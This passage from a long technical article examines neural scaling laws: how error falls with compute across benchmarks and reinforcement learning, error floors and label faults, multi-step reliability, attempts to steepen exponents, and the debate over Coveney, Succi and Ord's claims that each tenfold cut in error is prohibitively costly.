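The relation also depended on the text used to measure the loss. On HellaSwag, models trained on two different web collections followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on web pages, but one collection seemed much better than the other when they measured it on program code. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, switching from web pages to code reversed the ranking of the two collections.

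Small differences between experiments had similar effects. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. The groups gave models different numbers of answer choices on CommonsenseQA, and scores rose and fell in one group's results but improved smoothly in the other's. BoolQ scores showed no trend in one set of models, probably because their losses were too close together, but did show one in the other set, whose losses covered a wider range.

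These findings contradict the Apple results less than the two papers' titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues chose twelve popular benchmarks, kept the training method and text mixture fixed, and left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing. They also report that extrapolation is reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task. Many of the irregular curves may come from models below that threshold. But a developer who wants to cut error tenfold on a new task won't know in advance whether it will scale like the 18 predictable tasks or the 28 irregular ones.

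Keeping the training data fixed seems especially important. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have about the same abilities if they learned from the same data, even when their size, design and tokenizer differ. Loss is therefore a usable guide to ability within one developer's series of models, but a poor one for comparing models from different developers.

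Another response is to give up fixed formulas. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the results of publicly available models to predict how accuracy would develop. Its predictions for 66 tasks had an average error of 2.04%, compared with 3.29% for S-shaped curves. The network has no exponent to extrapolate, so its forecasts don't yield a compute multiple.

### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

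After next-token training, developers now use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the successful answers more likely. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how accuracy grows during this stage. Their compute figures count only the GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, not total training compute. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and, at regular intervals, had the model answer each one 16 times.

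They fitted the average share of correct answers with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting accuracy, R_max is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets the steepness. They preferred this to a power law because its fits were much more stable.

Well above C_mid, the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks almost exactly as C^(−B), so B corresponds to the exponent for error above a floor. In one comparison, B was about 2.0 for ScaleRL, the training recipe the team assembled from the best options. At that value, cutting the distance to the ceiling tenfold takes about three times as much compute. No exponent from next-token training in the studies so far is close to 2.0.

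The fitted curve for ScaleRL levels off at 61% accuracy, give or take two points. On that curve, about 39% of answers would still be wrong after unlimited training, so the model would never reach 90% on these problems. A steep exponent does little to help a developer who needs 99%, because it only brings the model to its ceiling faster.

The ceiling applies only to one model, one set of problems and one recipe, and Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise it. In an early version of the recipe, computing the model's final outputs with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it, though both slowed progress at first. A larger model, with 17 billion active parameters, had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A further tenfold cut in error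 would have to come from changes like these, but the compute it would need can't be estimated from the study, which doesn't fit a law for how the ceiling rises with model size.

The forecasts were accurate over a short range. The team used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run to predict accuracy up to 100,000 hours, and the measured accuracy stayed close to the prediction. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise found forecasts reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so for coding and planning. It also notes that the plateau usually appears later than most training runs reach. Before the plateau, a formula that adds a fixed number of percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute fits about equally well.

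The straight line and the S-shaped curve give very different predictions of the compute needed to cut error tenfold. Suppose accuracy is 90% and, on the straight line, each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points. Reaching 99% would then take 2.8 times as much compute, and going from there to 99.9% only 11% more. Soon afterwards accuracy would exceed 100%, which is impossible, so the straight line must fail in this range. The S-shaped curve avoids that result, but its ceiling depends on the last part of the run, which a developer with less compute never reaches.

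### Wrong answers in the answer key

Krajewski and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Vendrow and colleagues that found ambiguous or mislabelled questions in several popular benchmarks. As with ImageNet, such faults limit how far the measured error rate can fall, even if models keep improving.

With GSM8K's exponent of 0.37, going from 90% to 99% accuracy would take about 550 times as much training compute. If 0.5% of the questions had wrong labels and the model lost all of those points, it would take about 3,000 times as much.

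Krajewski and colleagues tried adding a ceiling to their formula:

−ln Q = A/C^α + E,

so that accuracy approaches e^(−E) instead of 100%. For seven of the twelve benchmarks, the best fit still had a ceiling of 100%. For LAMBADA it was 94.7%, and for PIQA and HellaSwag it was 90.3% and 91.2%. If those last two describe accuracy after the correction for guessing, as the formula does elsewhere in the paper, they correspond to ordinary scores of about 95% and 93%. In either case 99% would be out of reach on all three benchmarks, whose multiples in the table above range from 3,800 to 6 million.

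Forecasts for larger models were more accurate with the ceilings. The average forecast error fell from 1.5 to 0.2 points on PIQA, from 3.0 to 0.8 on HellaSwag and from 2.6 to 1.7 on LAMBADA. Some of that improvement may come from a change in the fitting method, since forecasts also improved for a few benchmarks without a ceiling. The team thinks the fitted ceilings of 77.6% for Winogrande and 51% for WebQS are probably wrong, because accuracy in the fitted runs was far from perfect. A fitted ceiling is more credible when someone has also read the questions and counted the flawed ones.

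### Tasks without a single right answer

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, published in July 2026, argues that many tasks have a limit that better labels can't remove. It defines a task's reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output Y before anyone sees the prompt X, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. The proof rests on a basic theorem of information theory, that processing a message can lose information about its source but never add any. A model works only from the prompt, so its output can't contain more information about the desired answer than the prompt does. Size, design and training data make no difference to this bound.

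The paper divides missing information into two kinds. The first exists and could be added to the prompt, such as a document the model hasn't seen or a customer's actual requirements. The second has no fixed value, so nothing can supply it, as when the best ending for a story depends on who reads it. A formal proof or a fully specified program has neither kind of missing information. A medical diagnosis may have only the first, which more tests can supply, and creative writing has the second.

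The ceiling, R*, is the share of uncertainty about the answer that the prompt removes, not a limit on accuracy. Suppose yes and no are equally common answers overall, but the prompt makes one of them 90% likely. The prompt then removes 0.53 of the one bit of uncertainty, so R* is 0.53. A model that always chooses the likelier answer is right 90% of the time, so the error floor is 10%, which can't be determined from R* alone. R* also counts every difference in wording as uncertainty, so for a task such as programming it makes sense only if all working programs count as the same answer.

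As evidence, the paper compares the best scores on published benchmarks with how closely the top models' scores bunch together. Nearly all the mathematics benchmarks with tightly bunched scores had top scores close to perfect. On most writing benchmarks, the top scores were bunched well below the maximum. Scores also levelled off well below perfect on Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering benchmarks with ambiguous questions. The theory predicts this pattern, but bunching can have other causes, including wrong labels and companies training their models on similar data.

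### Tasks with many steps

Benchmarks mostly score single answers, whereas a piece of work may require dozens of correct steps in a row. Suppose a task has k steps, each step fails independently with probability e, and a single failure ruins the result. The whole task succeeds with probability (1 − e)^k. When k·e is small, its failure rate is close to k·e. If the failure rate of each step follows the power law e = A·C^(−α), then

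failure rate of the task ≈ k·A·C^(−α).

Requiring k steps multiplies the constant by k but doesn't change the exponent, so each further nine on the long task takes the same compute multiple as on a single step. This result is exact under Krajewski and colleagues' formula, even when failures are common, because raising accuracy to the power k multiplies −ln Q by k. For the whole task, −ln Q is therefore k·A/C^α.

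The larger constant can still require far more compute. To make a task of k steps as reliable as a single step was before, a developer needs k^(1/α) times more compute. At α = 0.3, ten steps need 2,150 times more and a hundred steps need 4.6 million times more. To stay as reliable on a task ten times longer, a model needs one more nine of reliability per step, meaning a tenfold cut in its error rate per step. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, and it has to get 99.9% of steps right to do so 90% of the time.

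The steps in real tasks are seldom independent. If a model's failures cluster in a few hard tasks, fewer tasks fail than k·e predicts. If the model corrects some of its mistakes, only the uncorrected ones count. Errors can also build up faster than the calculation assumes when later steps depend on much earlier ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* argues that this happens more in long free-form writing than in code, and that checking the output at intervals reduces it.

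An error floor on each step also produces a higher floor on the whole task as the task gets longer. Suppose 0.1% of steps would go wrong however much compute the developer used. This hardly shows in a test of single steps, where a model could still reach 99.8% accuracy. Over 100 independent steps, it leaves a failure rate of 9.5%, so success on the whole task can just reach 90% (one nine) but never 99% (two nines).

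## What sets the exponent, and attempts to steepen it

A better training method can lower the constant, raise the exponent, or do both. For a large cut in error, raising the exponent matters far more. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has an error rate of 10%, and the error falls with a compute exponent of 0.1 and no floor. The table gives the training compute the developer would need with the old method, with a method that needs a tenth of the compute to reach any given error rate, and with one that doubles the exponent.

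| Target error | Old method | A tenth of the compute at every error rate | Exponent of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10^27 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 1% | 10^34 | 10^33 | 10^29 |
| 0.1% | 10^44 | 10^43 | 10^34 |

Lowering the constant by 21% reduces the compute needed tenfold, whatever the target error. Doubling the exponent reduces it by a factor of 100,000 for a tenfold cut in error and 10^10 for a hundredfold cut. The two improvements save the same amount of compute for a cut from 10% to 6.3%, and lowering the constant saves more for smaller cuts.

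A steeper method can also look worse at first. If it needed 1,000 times more compute than the old one to reach 10% error, its error would stay higher until both methods used 10^30 FLOP, far more than any training run has used so far. It would still reach 1% error with a hundredth of the old method's compute.

### The number of directions in the data

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) traces the exponent to the number of independent directions in which the data varies. A photograph contains millions of pixel values, but neighbouring pixels vary together, so a much smaller number of directions, d, may account for most differences between photographs.

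They treat a network with N parameters as dividing this d-dimensional space into about N cells, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a linear piece within each cell, its error there grows as the square of the width, because the true function curves away from the piece. Near their minimum, cross-entropy loss and squared error both grow roughly as the square of that error, and so as the fourth power of the width. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d), and the exponent is about 4/d.

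With d = 40, the exponent is 0.1. Using ten times as many parameters makes each cell about 6% narrower, and cutting loss tenfold takes 10^10 times as many parameters. Since 10^(1/α) equals 10^(d/4), adding 4 to d makes that multiple ten times larger. The value for d = 40 supports an argument, examined in the next section, that scaling is unsustainable.

The formula gives a parameter exponent, not a compute exponent, and assumes plentiful data. If the data exponent were also 0.1, the compute exponent would be 0.05, and cutting error tenfold would take 10^20 times as much compute.

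Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on networks trained to imitate randomly generated networks, which let them vary d and measure the exponent separately. The measured exponents agreed well with the formula. They also examined image classifiers and language models, where nobody can set d in advance. For language, the formula gives a d of about 53 from the parameter exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* objects that text consists of separate tokens and has no obvious smooth space for a network to divide up.

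### Predicting the exponent from text

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, published in February 2026, presents a theory that predicts the data exponent from two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict with more context.

The correlation falls as n^(−β), where n is the distance in tokens. In a limited training set, chance produces correlations too, and their size falls as one over the square root of the number of training tokens. A model can use a token n places back only if the real correlation is stronger than this noise. Usable context therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)), where D is the number of training tokens. The uncertainty about the next token, measured above its floor, falls as n^(−γ) with the length of context. Putting the two together gives

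data exponent = γ/(2β).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by OpenAI's models, β is 0.88. The correlation between tokens ten times further apart is 7.6 times weaker, so a model needs 7.6², or about 58, times more text to detect it. With γ = 0.325, ten times more context removes 53% of the uncertainty. Training on 58 times more text therefore cuts the uncertainty by 53%, which is an exponent of 0.185.

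| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent | Data multiple for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 250,000 (110,000 to 650,000) |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 10^7 (10^6 to 4 × 10^8) |

The team then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. They estimated the observed exponent by fitting the early part of the learning curve, extending the fit one point at a time. On WikiText, the 95% confidence interval overlapped the prediction even when the fit included all eight points. On TinyStories, it overlapped for fits of up to ten of the twelve points. This is a good result for a formula that has no adjustable numbers and predicts the exponent without using the loss curve. It is a looser test of the data multiple, because the WikiText prediction alone allows a 400-fold range.

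The theory assumes that a model quickly learns to use any context it can detect, so the length of usable context limits the model. The team checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that loss fell faster than the predicted overall rate. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and simple statistical models. Deep networks that satisfy it would have the same exponent on a given text and differ only in their constants.

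These experiments reached usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while current models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. On WikiText, the correlations also follow a different slope beyond about 32 tokens, so the formula would give a different exponent for a model that had learned to use longer contexts.

### Power laws from random walks

The theory derives a power law in the loss from power laws in the text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, from January 2026, shows that a power law in the loss can appear without them. The researchers built a random network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links and generated sequences by following links from point to point, choosing each link with equal probability. Neither the network nor the sequences contain a power law. The loss of two-layer transformers trained to predict the next point still followed one,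 with an exponent of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The squared error of the power-law fit was smaller than that of an exponential fit, by a factor of about 7 for parameters and 24 for data.

The team then moved step by step towards real language, generating text first from a table of which word pairs occur in web text, then from small transformers trained on web text. The compute columns below are calculated from the average exponents, assuming the best split between parameters and data, and refer to loss above the floor.

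| Training sequences | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Compute exponent | Compute multiple for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 200 |
| Text from word pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 700 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 9,000 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 15,000 |

To cut error tenfold, the same kind of model needs 75 times more additional compute on the richest of these sequences than on random walks. Most of the difference comes from the parameter exponent, while the data exponent stays near 0.5 for all the language-like sequences. A straight line on a scaling plot is therefore not evidence that the data contains power laws, though the data can still determine how steep the line is.

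The same experiments suggest that training settings may also affect the exponent. On real web text, the parameter exponent was about 0.35 with standard rules for initial weights and learning rates, and about 0.5 with rules designed to keep learning equally fast in wide and narrow networks. The higher exponent lowers the parameter multiple from 670 to 100. The team calls this result preliminary, and the two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size.

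*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) models mathematically how two learners could get different exponents from the same data. In the model, a task consists of separate patterns, and the pattern ranked j-th in importance contributes j^(−1.6) to the error. If a learner takes the patterns in order of importance, the remaining error falls as the 0.6 power of the number learned. A second learner skips an important pattern early on, and its unbroken run of learned patterns, counted from the most important, grows only as the 0.25 power of the total it has learned. Its exponent is between 0.15 and 0.40, depending on what it learns beyond the gap. To cut error tenfold, the first learner must learn 46 times as many patterns, and the second between about 300 and 5 million times as many. No one has measured the order in which a large language model learns such patterns, but the calculation does not rule out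 that a better method could steepen the curve.

### How to recognise a steeper curve

Most experiments cover two to four powers of ten in compute, and over that range small differences in slope are hard to separate from errors in tuning. Comparing compute at equal error helps. If an old method has exponent α₁ and a new one α₂, the factor by which the new method saves compute grows as

C^(α₂/α₁ − 1),

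where C is the compute the new method uses. If the exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale, and only the constant has changed. If the new exponent is twice the old one, the saving grows tenfold with every tenfold increase in compute. Nobody could miss that.

A 10% increase in the exponent is harder to confirm. Over a thousandfold range of compute, the compute saving only doubles. If the old method has an exponent of 0.05 and both methods start at the same loss, the new method's loss would be 3.4% lower at the end of the range. Good scaling forecasts are accurate enough to detect this gap, but a badly chosen learning rate in the old method's largest runs could also produce it. Yet raising the exponent from 0.05 to 0.055 would lower the compute multiple for a tenfold cut from 10^20 to about 10^18.

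A convincing test therefore requires tuning both methods at each scale and showing that the compute saved keeps growing with scale, ideally including a larger run whose result was forecast in advance. Comparing the compute each method needs to reach the same loss also avoids the need to know the loss floor, as long as both methods approach the same one. Comparing separately fitted exponents is less reliable because they change with the assumed floor.

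### Five optimizers

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* compares five optimizers on transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The new optimizer, ADANA, averages past adjustments over a memory that lengthens during training, whereas the standard AdamW keeps that memory at a fixed length. In a simplified mathematical model of learning, an optimizer of this kind has a provably larger exponent than plain gradient descent.

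Language models did not show the same effect. The team fitted a curve made of two power laws and a shared floor. The exponent that dominates at large scale was 0.030 for AdamW, ADANA and a more robust version of ADANA, and 0.029 for Muon and AdEMAMix. The exponent that dominates at small scale also varied little, from 0.211 to 0.218. The team concludes that the better optimizers shift the curve down without changing its slope.

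The compute savings, however, suggest a slightly larger exponent for ADANA. AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to match it, and the gap grew with model size. Even if the gap had grown from zero over the experiment's 20,000-fold range of compute, ADANA's exponent would be only about 3% larger than AdamW's. For an exponent near 0.05, that would divide the compute multiple needed to cut error tenfold by about five, leaving it around 10^20. Muon and AdEMAMix did well at small scale but lost some of their advantage as models grew.

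Wang cites another 2026 study, by Volkova and colleagues, that compared optimizers by holding the exponents fixed at AdamW's values and fitting only how efficiently each optimizer used parameters and data. Forecasts made this way were more stable than those that fitted separate exponents for each optimizer, which suggests that the differences between those exponents were partly noise.

### Changing the model

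Baidu found that changing the architecture left the data exponent almost unchanged, but it compared only fairly similar networks. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) compared designs that produce text in quite different ways. An ordinary language model writes one token after another, while a diffusion language model starts with a fully masked or random sequence and refines many positions at once.

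Researchers trained an ordinary model and three kinds of diffusion model on the same web text at five compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, and found the best model size at each budget. The loss curves had similar slopes. To match the ordinary model's loss, the best diffusion design needed about 14 times more compute, down from 16 before its training objective was improved. The other two needed 23 and 32 times more.

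The budgets cover only a 17-fold range, over which a 10% difference in exponents would change the compute ratio by about a third, so differences of that size could have gone undetected. The losses of diffusion models are also upper bounds, because their exact values are too hard to compute, so part of the gap may come from the measurement. A higher loss didn't always mean more wrong answers. After further training on school mathematics, one diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 65.8% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 62.9% for an ordinary model of the same size.

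Clearer changes in slope have come from designs that match the structure of a task. In one example Wang collects, networks predict the forces between atoms, and the exponents for parameters, data and compute all change when the design guarantees that rotating a molecule rotates the predicted forces with it. On artificial languages with a strict hierarchy, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, improve faster than transformers because their structure resembles the hierarchy. The equivalent for ordinary text isn't obvious. Wang also cites a language model that passes data through its middle layers twice and has a steeper compute curve than a comparable model without the loop. The two models also differed in width and attention settings, so the loop may not be the cause.

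### A recommendation system with a steeper slope

In *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Ding, Course and colleagues (2026) report that a new design at Meta has 5.3 times the "scaling efficiency" of its predecessor in training and 21.4 times in use. The system uses thousands of a person's earlier actions to predict which videos they will watch or share. The researchers measure error as the cross-entropy loss divided by the loss from always predicting the average rate.

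Ding and colleagues define scaling efficiency as the slope of a straight line through quality gain plotted against compute, on ordinary rather than logarithmic axes, so these figures are not ratios of exponents. A method that reached each level of quality with a fifth of the compute would have five times the slope but the same exponent.

The published results still suggest a steeper curve, because the new design improves relative to the old one as scale increases, as it would with a larger exponent. At the shortest history, the new design needed 40% more training compute than the old one to reach the same loss. But it matched the old design's best loss with about a fifth of the compute, based on interpolation between its results.

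Much of the growth probably comes from how the two designs handle long histories. The old design compares every action with every earlier action, so its compute grows with the square of the history's length, while the new one makes a limited number of comparisons per action. This change alone raised the training slope 2.7-fold. Longer histories also give the model more information about the user, which can lower the floor itself. The result is therefore good evidence that the new design uses less compute on long inputs, but weak evidence that it learns more from each operation on the same inputs.

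Each design has only three results. From the smallest version to the largest, the loss fell by only 0.44% with the old design and 0.78% with the new one. Fitted as a power law with no floor, the exponents would be about 0.0015 and 0.0047. Even with the larger exponent, cutting total loss tenfold would require scaling up by a factor of more than 10^200. Ding and colleagues assume a floor of zero and acknowledge that this makes the exponents too small.

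### Choosing the training examples

As a model trains on random examples, it could already have predicted a growing share of them. Sorscher and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, showed in theory that picking informative examples instead could make the error fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. Each tenfold cut in error would then take a fixed number of additional examples, rather than a fixed multiple of the number already used. If every further million examples halved the error, each tenfold cut would take about 3.3 million more.

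The theory requires a reliable way to rank examples by how much the model would learn from them. It also requires the developer to discard a larger share as the collection grows, so the raw data has to grow faster than the training set. The hardest examples are the most useful when data is plentiful, but easy ones are more useful when it is scarce. Sorscher and colleagues observed faster-than-power-law improvement with ResNets on three image collections, including ImageNet. But most existing ranking methods they tried worked poorly on ImageNet, and the best needed a lot of computation and a label for every image.

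Later tests found limits to data pruning. *Data Pruning and Neural Scaling Laws* (Ayed and Hayou, 2023) reports that choosing examples at random beats most ranking methods when the developer keeps 30% of the data or less, which is the heavy pruning that the exponential law depends on. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best degree of filtering depends on the compute budget, because a small, carefully chosen set helps in a short run but loses value in a long one as the model repeats the same examples. In translation, Bansal and colleagues had already found that removing bad sentence pairs lowered the constant but left the exponent at 0.278. Data selection still has the strongest theoretical case for beating a power law, but nobody has shown that the faster decline continues over many powers of ten.

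### Algorithmic progress since 2012

Another way to look for steeper curves is to compare models from different years. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText and on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. They fitted a formula like Chinchilla's, but with each parameter and training token counting for more every year. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. Applied to the period from 2014 to 2023, the central estimate implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 22,000.

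The formula is built so that progress lowers a constant and leaves the exponents the same from year to year. An advance that doubles the effective number of parameters, for example, is equivalent to lowering the constant in the parameter term. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents changed over time. These explained 88% to 91% of the variance in results left out of the fit, compared with about 91% for their preferred version. Published results therefore can't establish whether the curves became lower or steeper. Newer models were usually larger too, so both explanations predict similar losses for the models that exist.

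Lowering the constant can still reduce loss substantially when progress continues for years. With Chinchilla's compute exponent of 0.154 for loss above the floor, a 22,000-fold compute saving reduces that loss by 79%, which is two-thirds of a tenfold cut on a logarithmic scale. At the same pace, better algorithms alone would take a little over 13 years to supply the 3-million-fold saving needed for a tenfold cut. On a curve with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, the 22,000-fold saving reduces total loss by only 39%.

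Ho and colleagues caution that no pair of models in their data shows a saving anywhere near 22,000 times, and that some innovations may help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by removing important innovations from small models one at a time and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. They estimated from other studies that the rest added less than another factor of 10, so the total for small models was under 100.

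They then compared innovations at several scales. Most saved about the same proportion of compute at each scale, as a lower constant would. The saving from replacing LSTMs with transformers grew with compute because the two had different compute exponents. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the curves to the size of the leading models and accounted for a 6,930-fold saving, most of it from the transformer, which is within about a factor of three of the 22,000.

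Droppo and Elibol's results for speech agree with this, with compute exponents of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. At those values, the transformer's advantage in compute grows about 3.5-fold for every thousandfold increase in compute. Bansal and colleagues found no such difference between transformers and a hybrid with an LSTM decoder, but they measured data exponents, which don't reflect the extra compute a larger model needs.

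The figure of 6,930 depends on extending the LSTM curve to amounts of compute at which nobody has trained an LSTM. If that curve bends, the saving could be much larger or smaller. The evidence for a difference in slope is more direct, because it comes from models the team trained. Developers already have this gain, and the exponents near 0.05 that OpenAI and later teams measured include it, because they were measured on transformers.

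## The claim that each nine costs ten billion times more

Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi argue in *The wall confronting large language models* (2025) that, with an exponent of 0.1, each tenfold cut in error takes ten billion times more resources. They conclude that making language models reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure". Coveney, at University College London, and Succi, at the Italian Institute of Technology, work on computer simulation, where researchers judge a method by how fast its error falls as computation grows. Their claim is roughly right about the total loss of language models, but it poorly predicts how often models give wrong answers.

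### From a small exponent to an impossible cost

The argument starts from the exponents Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020: 0.095 for data, 0.076 for parameters and 0.050 for compute. Coveney and Succi take 0.1 as a "generous" value for all of them and assume that loss is the same as error. Cutting error tenfold then takes ten billion times more resources (10^(1/0.1)). With the compute exponent of 0.05, it takes 10^20 times more compute.

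They compare this with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by averaging random samples. Its error falls with an exponent of 0.5, so a tenfold cut takes 100 times as many samples, and scientists already consider that a lot of computation. But language models do much better than some other methods. A text of 1,000 letters is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A standard method that divides such a space into a regular grid would have an exponent of 0.002, so cutting its error tenfold would take 10^500 times as many grid points.

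The arithmetic is correct, but the figure of "ten billion times more compute" is calculated with an exponent close to the one for data. If the other premises held, compute would have to increase by a factor of 10^20. Even the smaller increase is far from feasible. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and Barnett estimates that ten billion times that would occupy all the AI hardware of 2023 for more than 600,000 years.

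Coveney and Succi also propose a reason for the small exponents. A network turns well-behaved random inputs into outputs with fat tails, where extreme values are common, and averages over such data converge slowly. In their worked example, the relevant spread is 100 times larger than for ordinary bell-curve data, so a given accuracy takes 10,000 times more samples. But this only multiplies the number of samples by a constant. Each further tenfold cut in error still takes 100 times more samples, as in any Monte Carlo calculation, so the example does not explain an exponent of 0.1.

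They add two caveats. Loss is only a "pseudo-metric" of quality, because zero loss is not obviously the best target and a slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm. Their analysis also covers only language models, not the reasoning models that developers produce with further training. They consider loss an even weaker measure for reasoning models. They doubt that systems built from language models will escape the problem, but they see promise in having a language model propose ideas that other software checks.

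### Ord's twentieth power

The philosopher Toby Ord had made a similar argument six months earlier in *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. With the 2020 exponents, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, parameters as the 13th and data as the 11th. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but in practice those powers are rarely above 3.

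Accuracy here means the reciprocal of loss, not the share of right answers. If Chinchilla's floor of 1.69 is correct, a perfect predictor has an accuracy of only 0.59, and a model with a loss of 2.00 has 0.50. Ord points out that Chinchilla's loss curve bends on logarithmic axes and interprets the bend as even worse scaling than a power law. That is true of total loss, but Ord doesn't consider a floor, which would produce the same bend even if the loss above it kept falling with a constant exponent.

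Ord draws a milder conclusion than Coveney and Succi, because poor scaling can still be worthwhile. When OpenAI published its curves, companies could afford training runs thousands of times larger than any before. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. At an exponent of 0.05, each step would lower the loss by only 19%, yet each made the models obviously more capable.

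Revenue may also rise much faster than technical measures of quality, since a system that could do half of all human work would be enormously valuable. Profits from each model could then pay for the next one until power, chips or data ran out. Models might also become good enough to improve their own training methods. Ord adds that the human brain learns from far less data, so a method with much better scaling may exist.

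### The objection about the floor

Critics object that the exponents are small partly because the fits ignore the floor, which Succi and Coveney call a pedestal. Succi and Coveney attribute this objection to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), which appeared two months before their own paper and tries to explain where scaling laws come from. Language models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the representations overlap and interfere. In theory, the error from this interference is inversely proportional to the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token.

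Liu and colleagues checked this on four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The losses extrapolated to a floor above zero at infinite width, which the team attributes to the uncertainty of language itself. With a constant in the fit for this floor, the rest of the width-related loss fell with an exponent of 0.91. Cutting that part tenfold takes a model 13 times wider, or about 590 times more parameters if the model's proportions change as Chinchilla's did. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* demonstrates the bias directly with six models in the Pythia family. Leaving out the floor nearly halves the fitted exponent and makes the fit's squared error almost ten times larger.

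Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extend the theory to compute. They write the loss as a floor plus three terms, which fall as 1/width, 1/depth and the cube root of 1/data. Cutting all three terms tenfold requires a model 10 times wider and 10 times deeper, trained on 1,000 times more text. Parameters grow as width squared times depth, so they increase 1,000-fold, and compute increases a millionfold. That corresponds to an exponent of 1/6, close to the exponents from re-fits of Chinchilla's data.

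The formula matches the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer models well, but most of that evidence comes from fits in which Liu and Gore set the exponents in advance and adjusted only the constants, which is a weaker test than fitting both. They share some of Coveney and Succi's pessimism, arguing that general features of today's networks determine the exponents and that near-term progress must come from lowering the constants. But in their formula a tenfold cut takes a million times more compute, not 10^20 times, and this applies only to the loss that a better model could avoid.

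### The answer of June 2026

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply that a floor does not rescue scaling. They write the loss as

L = L₀ + (L₁ − L₀)·N^(−α),

where N is the amount of data, parameters or compute, L₀ is the floor and L₁ is the loss at N = 1. They then calculate the local slope of total loss, which they call the running exponent. If α is 1/3 and the floor is a fraction p of L₁, the floor becomes larger than the rest of the loss once N exceeds ((1 − p)/p)³. That happens at N = 729 for p = 0.1, and at about a million for p = 0.01. Modern training runs are far beyond either size, so the slope that developers experience is small whatever the exponent above the floor.

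Succi and colleagues argue that p must be well above 0.01 because real losses fall so slowly. Chinchilla's fitted constants give a lower value, about 0.004 for the data term. But with those constants, the floor overtakes the data term at around 240 million tokens, and current models train on trillions. Succi and colleagues are therefore right that total loss falls slowly at large scale, even with a steeper exponent above the floor.

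However, the slope keeps shrinking towards zero rather than settling between 0.05 and 0.1. A small slope near a floor doesn't mean the model is learning slowly. For example, suppose a program estimates how often a fair coin lands heads and uses the estimate to predict the next flip. The floor is 0.693, the loss of a perfect predictor. After n flips, the program's average loss exceeds this floor by about 1/(2n).

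| Flips seen | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Local slope of total loss | Multiple implied by that slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.743 | 0.07 | 10^15 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.698 | 0.007 | 10^140 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.694 | 0.0007 | over 10^1,000 |

Each row takes ten times more flips than the one before and removes nine-tenths of the avoidable loss, and no method could do much better. But the program's running exponent makes it look hopeless, and worse with every row. The program is also a Monte Carlo calculation, the method that Coveney and Succi treat as the standard.

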